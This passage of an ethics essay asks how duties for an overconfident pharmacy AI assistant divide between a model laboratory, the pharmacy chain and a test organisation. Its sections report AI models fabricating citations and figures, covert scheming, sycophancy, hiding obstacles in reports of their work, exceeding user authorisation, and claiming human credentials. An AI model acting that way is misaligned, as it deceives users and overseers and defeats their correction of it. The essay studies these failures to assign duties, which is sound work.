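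A party's duty should depend on what it could find out with reasonable effort, as well as on what it already knows. Otherwise, a laboratory that never tested its model on medical questions would have no duty about them, while a more careful competitor that found a fault would acquire one. Someone may also know about a fault but have no power to fix it, such as a pharmacist who keeps correcting the assistant's mistakes at the counter. Because she knows about the mistakes, she has a duty to report them, and the pharmacy chain has a duty to give her a way to do so.

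### Capacity and benefit

A party's control is what it can change now, and its capacity is what it could do with its money and skills. In Collins's mountaineering example, if the injury is serious, the strongest climber should go down with the injured man in case he needs carrying. Judged by capacity, the duty falls to the laboratory, which has the engineers, the computers and probably the most money.

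Collins also describes five teenagers who do odd jobs for pocket money. While they are carrying a bookcase, Tim chats instead of watching his step, stumbles, and lets it slide down the stairs onto a child's foot. Everyone should lift the bookcase off as fast as they can, whoever was at fault. But Collins doesn't think strength or wealth should determine who pays the medical bill. Dawn, another of the teenagers, had stepped very carefully, and if she has to help pay, Tim has less reason to be careful next time.

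The pharmacy case has the same two stages. While the assistant is giving dangerous answers, whoever can stop it soonest should do so. That is probably the chain, which can block questions about medicines within minutes. If we then make the laboratory pay every later cost because it is rich, the chain has little reason to write better instructions. If capacity alone decided who had the duty, the duty would also fall on a large technology company that has excellent engineers but nothing to do with the assistant.

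Benefit also seems to apply to everyone, because the laboratory earns fees, the chain saves on staff, the test organisation gets attention, and some customers received quick and correct answers. But Collins's list refers more narrowly to benefiting from the victim's bad situation. The chain fits that description best, since false confidence keeps people away from the counter. The laboratory benefits in this way only if guessing raised its place in the ranking.

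Even then, someone who benefits may be unable to help. A rival pharmacy might gain customers after newspapers report the case, although it did nothing wrong and can't change the assistant. Benefiting is a better reason to make a party contribute money than to make it do the repair work.

### Accepted roles

Many duties come from the roles people take on. A company that runs pharmacies has taken on the role of giving customers sound information about medicines, and it keeps that role when it installs a chatbot. Relationships also matter. Collins thinks that if the mountaineer's injury is minor, his closest friend may be the right person to go with him, even if someone else is stronger. The customer chose this pharmacy and may have used it for years, but has probably never heard of the laboratory.

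If duties came only from promises, companies could avoid them by promising little, which was also the weakness of Cholvy and Garion's account. The laboratory's terms of use, which say the model is not for medical advice, are therefore a weak defence, particularly if it sold the model to a pharmacy chain knowing what the chain would do with it.

Agreements can also be unfair to the people who made them. Collins imagines that the teenagers vote four to one that Gareth, the poorest of them, will always pay the medical bills. She allows that Gareth may have to put up with this if he agreed to the voting procedure, but thinks the group is overlooking important moral reasons. A laboratory with few competitors could require every small pharmacy to pay for all the model's mistakes. The pharmacy's agreement wouldn't make the arrangement fair or mean that the pharmacy could prevent the mistakes.

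### The lowest cost of prevention

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should aim, as far as justice allows, to minimise the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them. One way to do this is to place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to prevent the accidents that are worth preventing.

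Suppose a laboratory's model serves a number of pharmacy chains, and each chain's assistant causes 100 units of expected harm. The laboratory can retrain the model once, which costs 400 and removes 80% of the harm everywhere. Or each chain can correct its own assistant, which costs 20 and removes 60% of the harm there. If there are *n* chains, the net savings are:

$$\text{laboratory's fix: } 80n - 400 \qquad\qquad \text{chains' fixes: } (60-20)n = 40n$$

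The two are equal when *n* is 10. With fewer chains, it is better for them to make their own corrections, and with more, it is better for the laboratory to retrain the model:

| Number of chains | Laboratory's fix only | Chains' fixes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 200 | −40 |
| 10 | 400 | 400 | 320 |
| 50 | 3,600 | 2,000 | 3,200 |

In this example, where the chains are alike, doing both fixes is never the best choice. After the laboratory's fix, each chain has 20 units of harm left, so its own fix would remove only 12 units and still cost 20. But a chain with many elderly customers might start with 200 units of expected harm. The laboratory's fix would leave it with 40, and its own fix would then remove 24 units at a cost of 20. A second fix is worthwhile when a chain starts with more than about 167 units.

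The example also shows why the right party might not act on its own. With fifty chains, the laboratory would have to spend 400 units to prevent 4,000 units of harm to other people. The chains could cover this by paying 8 units each, but each would prefer the others to pay. If the harm falls on injured customers instead of the chains, neither the laboratory nor the chains save anything by preventing it.

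Giving the duty to whoever can prevent errors at the lowest cost can place it on the wrong party. The cheapest option might be for customers to check every answer with a pharmacist, but that would make the victims responsible for a fault that the companies created. A laboratory could also escape the duty through poor design. If it designs a model whose confidence is very hard to adjust, its fix might cost 4,000 instead of 400, and the duty would move to the chains. We should therefore compare costs at the time when the laboratory was still choosing the design.

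In a later article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed looking for the party best placed to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. This test makes knowledge and control relevant again. The laboratory knows what retraining costs, but only the chains know how many of their customers ask about blood thinners.

### Where to place a safety rule

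In the cost example, each party's fix costs the same whatever the other does. In practice a company may do less because it expects another to do more. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with game theory. Their model extends *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), in which a developer of general-purpose AI sells to one or more businesses that adapt it, by adding a regulator. They call the developer the generalist and the adapting business the specialist, which in the pharmacy case are the laboratory and the chain. The simplest version goes as follows:

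1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the laboratory, the chain or both.
2. The laboratory and the chain agree how to split the revenue.
3. The laboratory brings the product to a safety level $\beta_0$, or stays out of the market.
4. The chain brings it to a final level $\beta_1$, which can't be lower than $\beta_0$, or stays out.
5. The two share the revenue. If either stayed out, both get nothing.

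Revenue is *r* for each unit of final safety, and the laboratory receives a share *δ* of it. Each party's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so every further improvement costs more than the last:

$$U_{\text{lab}} = \delta r\beta_1 - c_0\beta_0^2 \qquad\qquad U_{\text{chain}} = (1-\delta)r\beta_1 - c_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

We can check how the model behaves by setting *r* and both cost factors to 1 and splitting the revenue equally. The formulas then give these results:

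| Minimum safety | Laboratory reaches | Final safety | Laboratory's profit | Chain's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the chain | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the chain | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the laboratory | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the laboratory, 1 for the chain | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The second row shows the effect that Laufer and colleagues call backfiring. Without a rule, each party adds 0.25. If the laboratory added nothing, the chain would still stop at 0.25, and the laboratory would lose revenue. Once the law requires the chain to reach 0.49, the laboratory can stop investing and leave the whole investment to the chain. It loses 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs. The chain accepts this because a tiny profit is better than none. The final product is slightly less safe than it would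 be without the rule.

With these numbers, a legal minimum below 0.375 for the chain changes nothing, because the laboratory still does better by investing. Between 0.375 and 0.5, the laboratory stops investing and safety falls to the minimum. A minimum of 0.38 would therefore reduce safety by almost a quarter. At 0.5 or above, the rule can't reduce safety, because it requires at least as much as there was without it. Above 2, however, no split of the revenue would let both parties break even, so there would be no product.

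Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this form, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire, provided both parties get part of the revenue. The range of harmful rules is wider when the generalist gets a larger share. The parties can't avoid the effect by renegotiating the split. In an example with the same minimum of 0.49, where they choose the split that gives the largest total profit, the laboratory takes about 88% of the revenue, the chain makes no profit, and safety is again 0.49.

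The outcome in the last row of the table is better for everyone than having no rule, but the two companies couldn't reach it through promises alone. If the laboratory invested 0.5 voluntarily, the chain would do best to add only 0.25, leaving the laboratory with a profit of 0.125. Since the laboratory can foresee this, it doesn't invest. A rule that binds both companies lets each rely on the other, which may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

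Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which the parties invest in performance as well as safety, and found that some rules were harmful and others mutually beneficial. In another example, with one generalist and three specialists, a rule that applied only to the specialists made the product less safe in two of the three fields.

How far this applies to the pharmacy depends on whether safer products earn more, as the model assumes. If they do, companies invest in safety even without a rule. But if customers can't tell whether an assistant is well calibrated, and like it to sound sure, calibration may earn the companies nothing. In the simplest version of the model, neither company would then invest in it, so safety would be zero without a rule and no rule could lower it. The danger that a rule will backfire is greatest where the market already rewards some safety. The model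 also assumes that the regulator can measure safety on a single scale and enforce the minimum perfectly.

Wang and colleagues doubt that regulators can set useful standards for general-purpose models. The risks of a model that writes children's stories have little in common with those of one that drafts legal documents, so a rule for the model itself tends to rely on technical features, such as the computing power used in training, that are poor indicators of either. They recommend regulating uses and their effects instead. This does not conflict with the warning from Laufer and colleagues, which is about weak rules for specialists alone, because Wang and colleagues want regulators to consider everything that contributes to the risk of a given use. The third row of the table also shows that a strict rule for the chain alone can produce as much safety as rules for both. However, the chain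 then makes no profit while the laboratory makes more than it would without any rule, which is hard to defend if the laboratory helped to cause the problem.

### When the grounds conflict

If fifty chains use the model, cost and capacity are both reasons to give the duty to the laboratory. Accepted role and benefit are reasons to give it to the chain. Causal contribution is also a reason to include the test organisation, which the other grounds mostly leave out. Each company can appeal to the ground that suits it, so it matters whether some grounds outrank others.

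One position is that whoever wrongly caused the problem should fix it, and that other parties have a duty only if the wrongdoer can't. This fits most people's reaction to Tim and the bookcase, and it gives everyone a reason to be careful. It works less well for prevention, because nobody may have done anything wrong yet. If somebody has, finding out who can take years, while the assistant keeps answering questions.

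Miller rejects any fixed order. Under his "connection theory", the duty goes to the party with the strongest connection to the problem, judged case by case. Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and distributing responsibilities*, objects that a state could then be causally and morally responsible for suffering elsewhere without having to remedy it, because another state has a stronger connection of some other kind. Similarly, a laboratory with great resources might have to correct the effects of a chain's reckless instruction while the chain did nothing. Brooks also objects that the theory has no mechanism to make states carry out their assigned duties.

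Collins likewise thinks that the strength of each ground depends on the context, but she lets the grounds add up. If the person who injured the mountaineer is also his sister and an excellent climber, all three facts support giving her the duty. Collins also suggests that we may be able to demand greater sacrifices from someone who is to blame than from someone who is merely able to help.

She also has a method for sharing costs among the members of an organised group. It first divides the cost among the grounds according to their strength, and then divides each portion among the members according to how far that ground applies to them. The three companies aren't a group of this kind, but the method can be extended to them. Suppose correcting the assistant costs 300 units, and causation counts twice as much as capacity. Causation then accounts for 200 units and capacity for 100. If the laboratory,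 the chain and the test organisation contributed 50%, 40% and 10% to the problem, and have 80%, 20% and none of the capacity to fix it, they pay:

$$\text{laboratory } 100 + 80 = 180, \qquad \text{chain } 80 + 20 = 100, \qquad \text{test organisation } 20 + 0 = 20$$

Unlike a rule that chooses one party, this method gives even parties with weaker connections a share of the duty, which answers much of Brooks's worry. But the percentages are hard to settle, because Collins claims only that we can sometimes roughly compare the strength of the grounds, and three companies with money at stake would dispute every figure. The method also leaves a gap when a responsible party no longer exists. If the laboratory has gone bankrupt, nobody is left to bear its share for causing the problem. Collins fills such gaps by using other grounds, so the chain might have to cover part of the laboratory's share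 because it still benefits from the assistant.

Calabresi gives priority to reducing costs but treats justice as a veto. We choose the cheapest way to prevent harm unless it is unfair, as making customers check every answer would be. This gives definite results when the costs are known and the unfairness is obvious. It is less helpful when people disagree about what is unfair, because a veto doesn't settle how much extra cost to accept to avoid a mild injustice.

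Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, propose allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The business that the regulator already supervises, such as a bank, would remain primarily responsible, but its suppliers would have duties too. Keeping one party primarily responsible means that a customer always knows whom to approach. The pharmacy chain is the natural choice because it is the only party the customer has dealt with. But the chain can be the first to answer a complaint without doing all the work, and with fifty chains it would be wasteful for each to correct the same fault in the laboratory's model.

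Some of the conflict disappears if we separate the duty to act from the duty to pay. Control, knowledge and cost mostly bear on who should act, since they concern who can prevent the harm and how easily, while fault and benefit mostly bear on who should pay. So the chain can have a duty to block drug questions today even if the laboratory caused the overconfidence and should bear the expense. Whether the chain could make the laboratory pay would depend on their contract and on liability rules.

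## What developers owe

The laboratory can owe the customer on blood thinners only what it can do, so its duties depend on what it can change, at which stage of training, and how reliably.

### Why prediction favours calibration

During pretraining, a language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. The developer adjusts the model to reduce its cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to whatever actually came next, averaged over the training text. Suppose "take this tablet with" continues with "food" in 70% of cases and with "water" in the rest, and the model gives "food" a probability of *p*. Its average loss is:

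$$L(p) = -0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

The average loss is 0.61 if *p* is 0.7, 0.76 if *p* is 0.9, and 1.39 if *p* is 0.99. An overconfident model loses more in the 30% of cases where the next word is "water" than it gains in the others, so training moves *p* towards 0.7.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the point to whole statements. It takes all the statements that a model rates as more probable than a certain threshold, and compares how often the model produces them with how often they occur in the training text. If the two frequencies differ, the developer could lower the loss simply by multiplying all those probabilities by the same factor, so pretraining should leave only a small difference. A match at a single threshold is weaker than full calibration, but tests have often found that base models (those fresh from pretraining) are well calibrated.

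That helps the customer less than it seems to, because the model's probabilities match its training text, which may be wrong about medicines. They are also probabilities of words, and the customer never sees them. A model can give the word "safe" a probability of 60% and then write that it is 95% sure.

Even a well-calibrated base model will sometimes make things up. Kalai and colleagues show this for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. After pretraining, though, a developer can teach the model to abstain. A program that answered from a reliable database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never state a falsehood. Released models can still guess when they don't know the answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's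 birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that no developer can eliminate such errors. One of its proofs lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the right answer to each question as something other than the corresponding model's answer, so every model is wrong at least once. But the facts about drug interactions, unlike the right answers in the proof, don't depend on what a model says. The paper also proves that a program that must answer yes or no will be wrong infinitely often about whether other programs ever finish running. A model that may say "I don't know" can avoid those false answers, but it leaves some questions unanswered. These limits don't excuse a laboratory whose model sounds more certain than its accuracy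 justifies.

### What reinforcement learning changes

After pretraining, developers often train models with reinforcement learning. One common form gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A correct answer earns the same point whether the model says it is 99% sure or 55% sure, so this reward does nothing to keep stated confidence accurate.

The best-known evidence comes from charts OpenAI published in 2023, which compare GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. They report the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The error rose from 0.007 to 0.074, or from about one percentage point to seven. "Confidence" here meant the probability GPT-4 gave to the letters A to D, not anything it told a user.

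Later work looked at stated confidence, and the picture is more complicated. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 20,000 questions that each came with eight paragraphs of text. Answering required two particular paragraphs, and the researchers had removed one or both of them from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense:

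| Model | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for calibration too | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The base model's stated confidence was badly calibrated, whatever its word probabilities were like. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved calibration on the trained task but worsened it on the others, probably because the model's answers nearly always expressed certainty. Its calibration error matched the share of questions it got wrong, which was 37% on the trained task (an error of 0.37) and 46% on the others (0.46). If so, calibration improved on the trained task only because the model was right more often. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating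 right answers from wrong ones.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

The last row of the table shows the method that Damani and colleagues propose. They subtract a penalty called the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. Let *c* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let *q* be the stated confidence. The reward is:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is:

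$$E[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, *q*, equals the probability that its answer is right, *p*. For an answer that is 70% likely to be right, the expected reward is 0.49 if the model says "70% sure", 0.45 if it says "90% sure" and 0.40 if it claims certainty. When *q* equals *p*, the expected reward is *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

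The choice of penalty matters because a logarithmic one can reward deliberately wrong answers. Under it, a model that states its confidence accurately can expect about −0.19 points for an answer that is 50% likely to be right. It can get 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and adding "0% sure", which would make it perfectly calibrated but useless. With the Brier score, the same trick also earns 0, but an answer with an accurately stated confidence of *p* earns *p*² on average, which is never less. The danger may be mostly theoretical, since *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that Damani and colleagues gave no concrete evidence of models doing this on practical datasets. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) finds a different weakness in that a correct answer with 0% confidence earns no more than a wrong one. Its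 remedies include cutting the penalty to a third, so that every correct answer earns at least two thirds of a point and no wrong answer earns more than zero.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether the reward was necessary. Telling the ordinary model to analyse its own uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained for calibration had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip that analysis. This affects how to divide the duties, because it suggests that a pharmacy chain's instructions can't achieve most of what the laboratory can achieve by training.

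However, the method's error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. The experiments used one small model and questions with short answers that a program can mark, unlike a conversation about someone's medication. In a version trained on mathematics, an extra preparatory stage lowered the error on other tasks from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on those tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that this kind of training works only with the confidence levels a model already produces, so a model that rarely says "40% sure" will rarely be rewarded for saying it.

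### Honesty needs separate work

None of this makes a model honest about what it has done. In September 2026, OpenAI described an unreleased agent that had to list lakes above a certain size and cite a web page as evidence. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, the agent found the right lakes but no page it could cite, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that. A test of accuracy would have missed the problem because the answer was correct.

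OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports a study with the evaluation company Apollo Research that measured how often models took "covert actions", defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. The researchers counted these actions separately from whether the model completed the task correctly. They then trained versions of two OpenAI models to read and reason about written rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

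The effect is large, but OpenAI itself gives reasons for caution. Some serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better because they recognised they were being tested. The results also depend on researchers being able to read and trust a model's reasoning. Both models are now old, but the study shows that a developer can train for honesty as a goal in its own right.

User ratings can't replace such tests, because a user who doesn't notice being deceived will give a good rating. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) had 193 people rate chatbots after sessions designed to bring out errors. On a scale from −1 to +1, participants gave factual accuracy 0.34 and non-deceptive presentation only 0.09. People seem to judge the two separately, but nobody checked whether their judgments were right.

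### Training, measuring and disclosing

A published method greatly improves calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, at least on a small scale, so the laboratory can no longer say that calibration is beyond anybody's control. It has a duty to train for calibration, by this method or a better one, because false confidence about medicines can put people in hospital and only the laboratory controls the model's original training. The duty is only to do its part, since results on new tasks are uncertain and the chain can still change how the assistant talks.

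The duty to train for honesty includes checking which behavior the rewards reinforce. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI found one of its grading tools rated a model that refused covertly higher than one that refused openly. A developer that builds such a tool by accident is training its model to lie, even though the developer itself hasn't lied to anybody, and nobody outside the company can notice.

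Measurement is the least demanding duty, and the one developers have the least excuse to neglect. They should measure honesty and calibration separately, as OpenAI has partly begun to do. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model, has one section on hallucinations and another on deceptive interactions with users. Developers also have to choose test questions that resemble the model's intended uses. In the experiment with Qwen, anyone who looked only at the trained task would have reported an error of 0.03 and missed the error of 0.21 elsewhere.

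A developer knows its model's test results and should disclose them to a pharmacy chain that deploys the model, because the chain needs them to decide which questions the assistant may answer. The chain can't make that decision from a notice that "AI can make mistakes." If the developer reported that the model is right about drug interactions 40% of the time when it says "70% sure," the chain would have a reason to send those questions to its pharmacists.

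OpenAI described the agent with the lakes under a new framework for publishing what it calls misalignment reports. Engadget reports that the company had been disclosing such behaviour less often than it wanted and meant the framework to speed up disclosure. In another of the six incidents, a model that couldn't find some earnings figures for a California county invented them and presented them as coming from a legitimate source. Businesses can learn from these reports what kinds of failure to look for. But OpenAI chooses which incidents to publish, and nobody can work out a failure rate from six anecdotes.

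### Withholding and withdrawing

Sometimes training fails and disclosure isn't enough, because customers will rely on the model anyway. The developer can then withhold the model or, if it is already in use, withdraw it.

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people were then using in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. OpenAI began to restore the previous version within days. In a review that May, it explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but other results looked good and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it didn't catch the problem until after release. The episode shows how a reward for pleasing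 people can make a model less honest without anyone intending it.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done in some tests and was more deceptive than its predecessor. OpenAI also shelved it because it went beyond what users had authorised. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make a model push through obstacles while staying within its permissions. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI kept the underlying base model and planned to look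 for the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November 2026. It is doubtful that OpenAI had solved the problem. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception" and devotes a page to it. How GPT-6.1 reported its work was one of OpenAI's two reasons for holding it back. The quoted comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-6.2 Astra was better or worse than GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it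 was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

The decision about GPT-6.1 shows that a leading developer can hold back a finished model despite heavy commercial pressure to release it. It is weaker evidence about what standard a model should have to meet. If a developer only has to roughly match its last release, small declines can add up to a large one. But if it has to improve on every measure, it may never release anything, and users lose whatever else the new model does better. A fixed minimum for each serious use avoids both problems. For example, the laboratory could decide, before seeing any results, not to offer a model for questions about medicines if its stated confidence there is off by more than five percentage points.

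The duty to withhold is also easier to defend when people have an alternative. OpenAI could return to the earlier GPT-4o, and its customers still had GPT-6 Astra while they waited. Withholding a model would do more harm at a clinic with no pharmacist and no earlier version of the assistant, where a flawed model with a clear warning might be better than none.

### Uses the developer didn't plan for

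A developer could object that it can't train or test a model for uses it never imagined, or withhold the model because of them. It may first learn that its model is being used as a pharmacy assistant when a newspaper reports an accident.

Developers can't be expected to foresee every use of a model, but most uses aren't that surprising. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took a sample of real conversations between users and an earlier model and had the new model answer instead, a method it calls deployment simulation. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that on real coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, about one in 400 ended with the model doing something that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as inventing research results. A developer that looked through past conversations in the same way would find people asking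 about painkillers, even if it hadn't thought of that use in advance.

The method works only for developers that already have users and permission to study their conversations. It can't show how people will use an ability that earlier models lacked. Old conversations also don't contain the instructions a new business will write, such as the chain's instruction to sound confident.

However, the laboratory doesn't need to know how cautious each business wants to be. A quiz website may accept answers that are 50% likely to be right, while a pharmacy may want 99%. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts with a reward that depends on the acceptable risk of error and averages it over all levels of risk. If every level counts equally, the result has the same form as the reward Damani and colleagues use. A model trained this way gives a single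 confidence level for each answer, and each business can set its own cut-off.

Even when a laboratory can't foresee how its model will be used, it knows that calibration tends to be worse on unfamiliar questions. It can publish the list of subjects it tested and warn businesses not to rely on the model's stated confidence for anything else. The objection that laboratories can't foresee every use therefore limits what they have to test, but gives them more to disclose. It doesn't excuse a laboratory that sold its model to a pharmacy chain, because that laboratory could foresee questions about medicines.

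### Models that nobody can recall

The objection is stronger for open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights (the numbers produced by training), so anyone can run the model privately and train it further. The developer can't withdraw the copies and doesn't see the conversations.

Alibaba published Qwen2.5-7B for anyone to use. Starting from its weights, Damani and colleagues at MIT produced one model that was worse calibrated than the original on unfamiliar tasks and another that was much better calibrated. Alibaba had no control over either result, so it can't have a duty to ensure that every version of its model is well calibrated.

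Before publishing a model's weights, though, a developer can train the model for honesty and calibration, measure both, and publish the results with the weights. Because it can't withdraw the model later, it has to decide whether to release it more carefully than OpenAI needed to with GPT-4o. If OpenAI had published the weights of its sycophantic GPT-4o update, that version would still be available today. One precaution is to offer a model as an online service for a few months and study how it fails in real use before publishing the weights.

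After publication, the developer can still release corrected versions and lists of known faults. This is worth doing even though some people who run the old version will never see them.

Publishing weights also has advantages for calibration. The MIT researchers could repair Alibaba's model without asking, whereas customers of a closed model have to wait for its developer. A pharmacy chain that runs its own copy knows that the model won't change overnight, so its test results stay valid for longer. Although other people can also spoil a published model, a developer may reasonably count their ability to improve it in favour of release.

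A developer's responsibility for what others do to its model depends partly on how predictable their changes are. If criminals retrain the model to deceive people, they are mainly responsible for the deception. But many businesses will train it further on their own documents, and if that alone makes it overconfident, the developer could have found out by training a copy on a typical company's data before release and measuring its calibration again. If the calibration error rises sharply in this test, the developer should warn the businesses.

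## What deployers owe

Even if the laboratory does all of this, the pharmacy chain can still change how honest and well calibrated its assistant is without training a model from scratch. The simplest way is to write instructions for the model. The chain can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the chain's own examples. It can connect the assistant to a collection of documents, so that software finds relevant passages and passes them to the model along with the question. If the collection includes a ten-year-old leaflet on blood thinners, the assistant may repeat outdated advice, however good the model is. The chain also designs the screen on which customers read the answers and decides whether to show the model's stated confidence there.

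Instructions, documents and filters don't change the model, and a deployer can remove them within minutes. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and its effects are harder to predict.

### Instructions

Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked sixteen open-weight models about their expertise, with questions such as "How did you acquire your knowledge?" In some conversations, the models had no instructions or only a line saying they were AI assistants. In others, the instructions gave them a human profession, such as neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience. Each model had 50 four-question conversations under each of six conditions, for a total of 19,200 answers.

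The models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of their answers when they had no assigned profession. That figure fell to an average of 36.2% when they were assigned one, ranging from 60.1% for a financial adviser to 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. Some models described a medical school and a surgical residency they had never attended.

These models may not have been lying. They were never asked outright whether they were AIs, and they may have treated the profession as a role to play. But a customer who reads about the residency doesn't know the model is playing a role. The experiment also shows that a neutral test can reveal little about how a model behaves under instructions, since a model could be nearly perfect at disclosing that it was an AI in the neutral setting and very poor at it when given instructions.

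The wording of the added instruction made a large difference. In a second experiment, the AI playing a neurosurgeon disclosed that it was an AI in 22.7% of answers. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" to its instructions raised this only to 26.2%, while adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. A business that only tells its assistant to be honest has probably achieved very little.

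An instruction can make a model less reliable even if it has nothing to do with honesty. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on questions based partly on satire and other false stories. Compared with neutral instructions, instructions to answer briefly made 11 of the models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. The paper suggests that a short answer leaves no room for the explanation needed to reject a false claim. A pharmacy chain could easily cause the same problem by asking for answers that fit on a phone screen.

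Prompt wording also affects the confidence a model states. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that adding certain short phrases to a prompt changed many models' calibration while their accuracy stayed about the same. For one model, Nemotron, calibration improved, with the error falling from 0.415 to 0.334. Few businesses would know which phrases in their own instructions have such effects.

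### Fine-tuning

Many businesses want their assistant to sound friendly. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tests how friendliness affects accuracy. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models on the new replies and compared each with its original version on questions that have definite answers.

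The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 8.6 points higher on medical questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. Fine-tuning three of the models on "cold" versions of the same replies barely raised the error rate and sometimes lowered it, so the warmth probably caused the extra errors, not fine-tuning in general. When the researchers instructed those three models to be warm instead of fine-tuning them, the effects were similar but weaker and less consistent.

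The experiment measured accuracy and agreement with users, so it doesn't directly show that the models became less honest or less well calibrated. The models are also no longer new. But it should worry deployers that standard tests mostly missed the change. In tests of general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A pharmacy chain that relied on such tests would have concluded that its friendlier assistant was as reliable as before.

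Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also became more likely to deceive and gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as suggesting that a bored user look for expired medicines to get woozy on. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

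Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user in the examples had asked for it, say for a lesson on security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the examples matters as well as their content.

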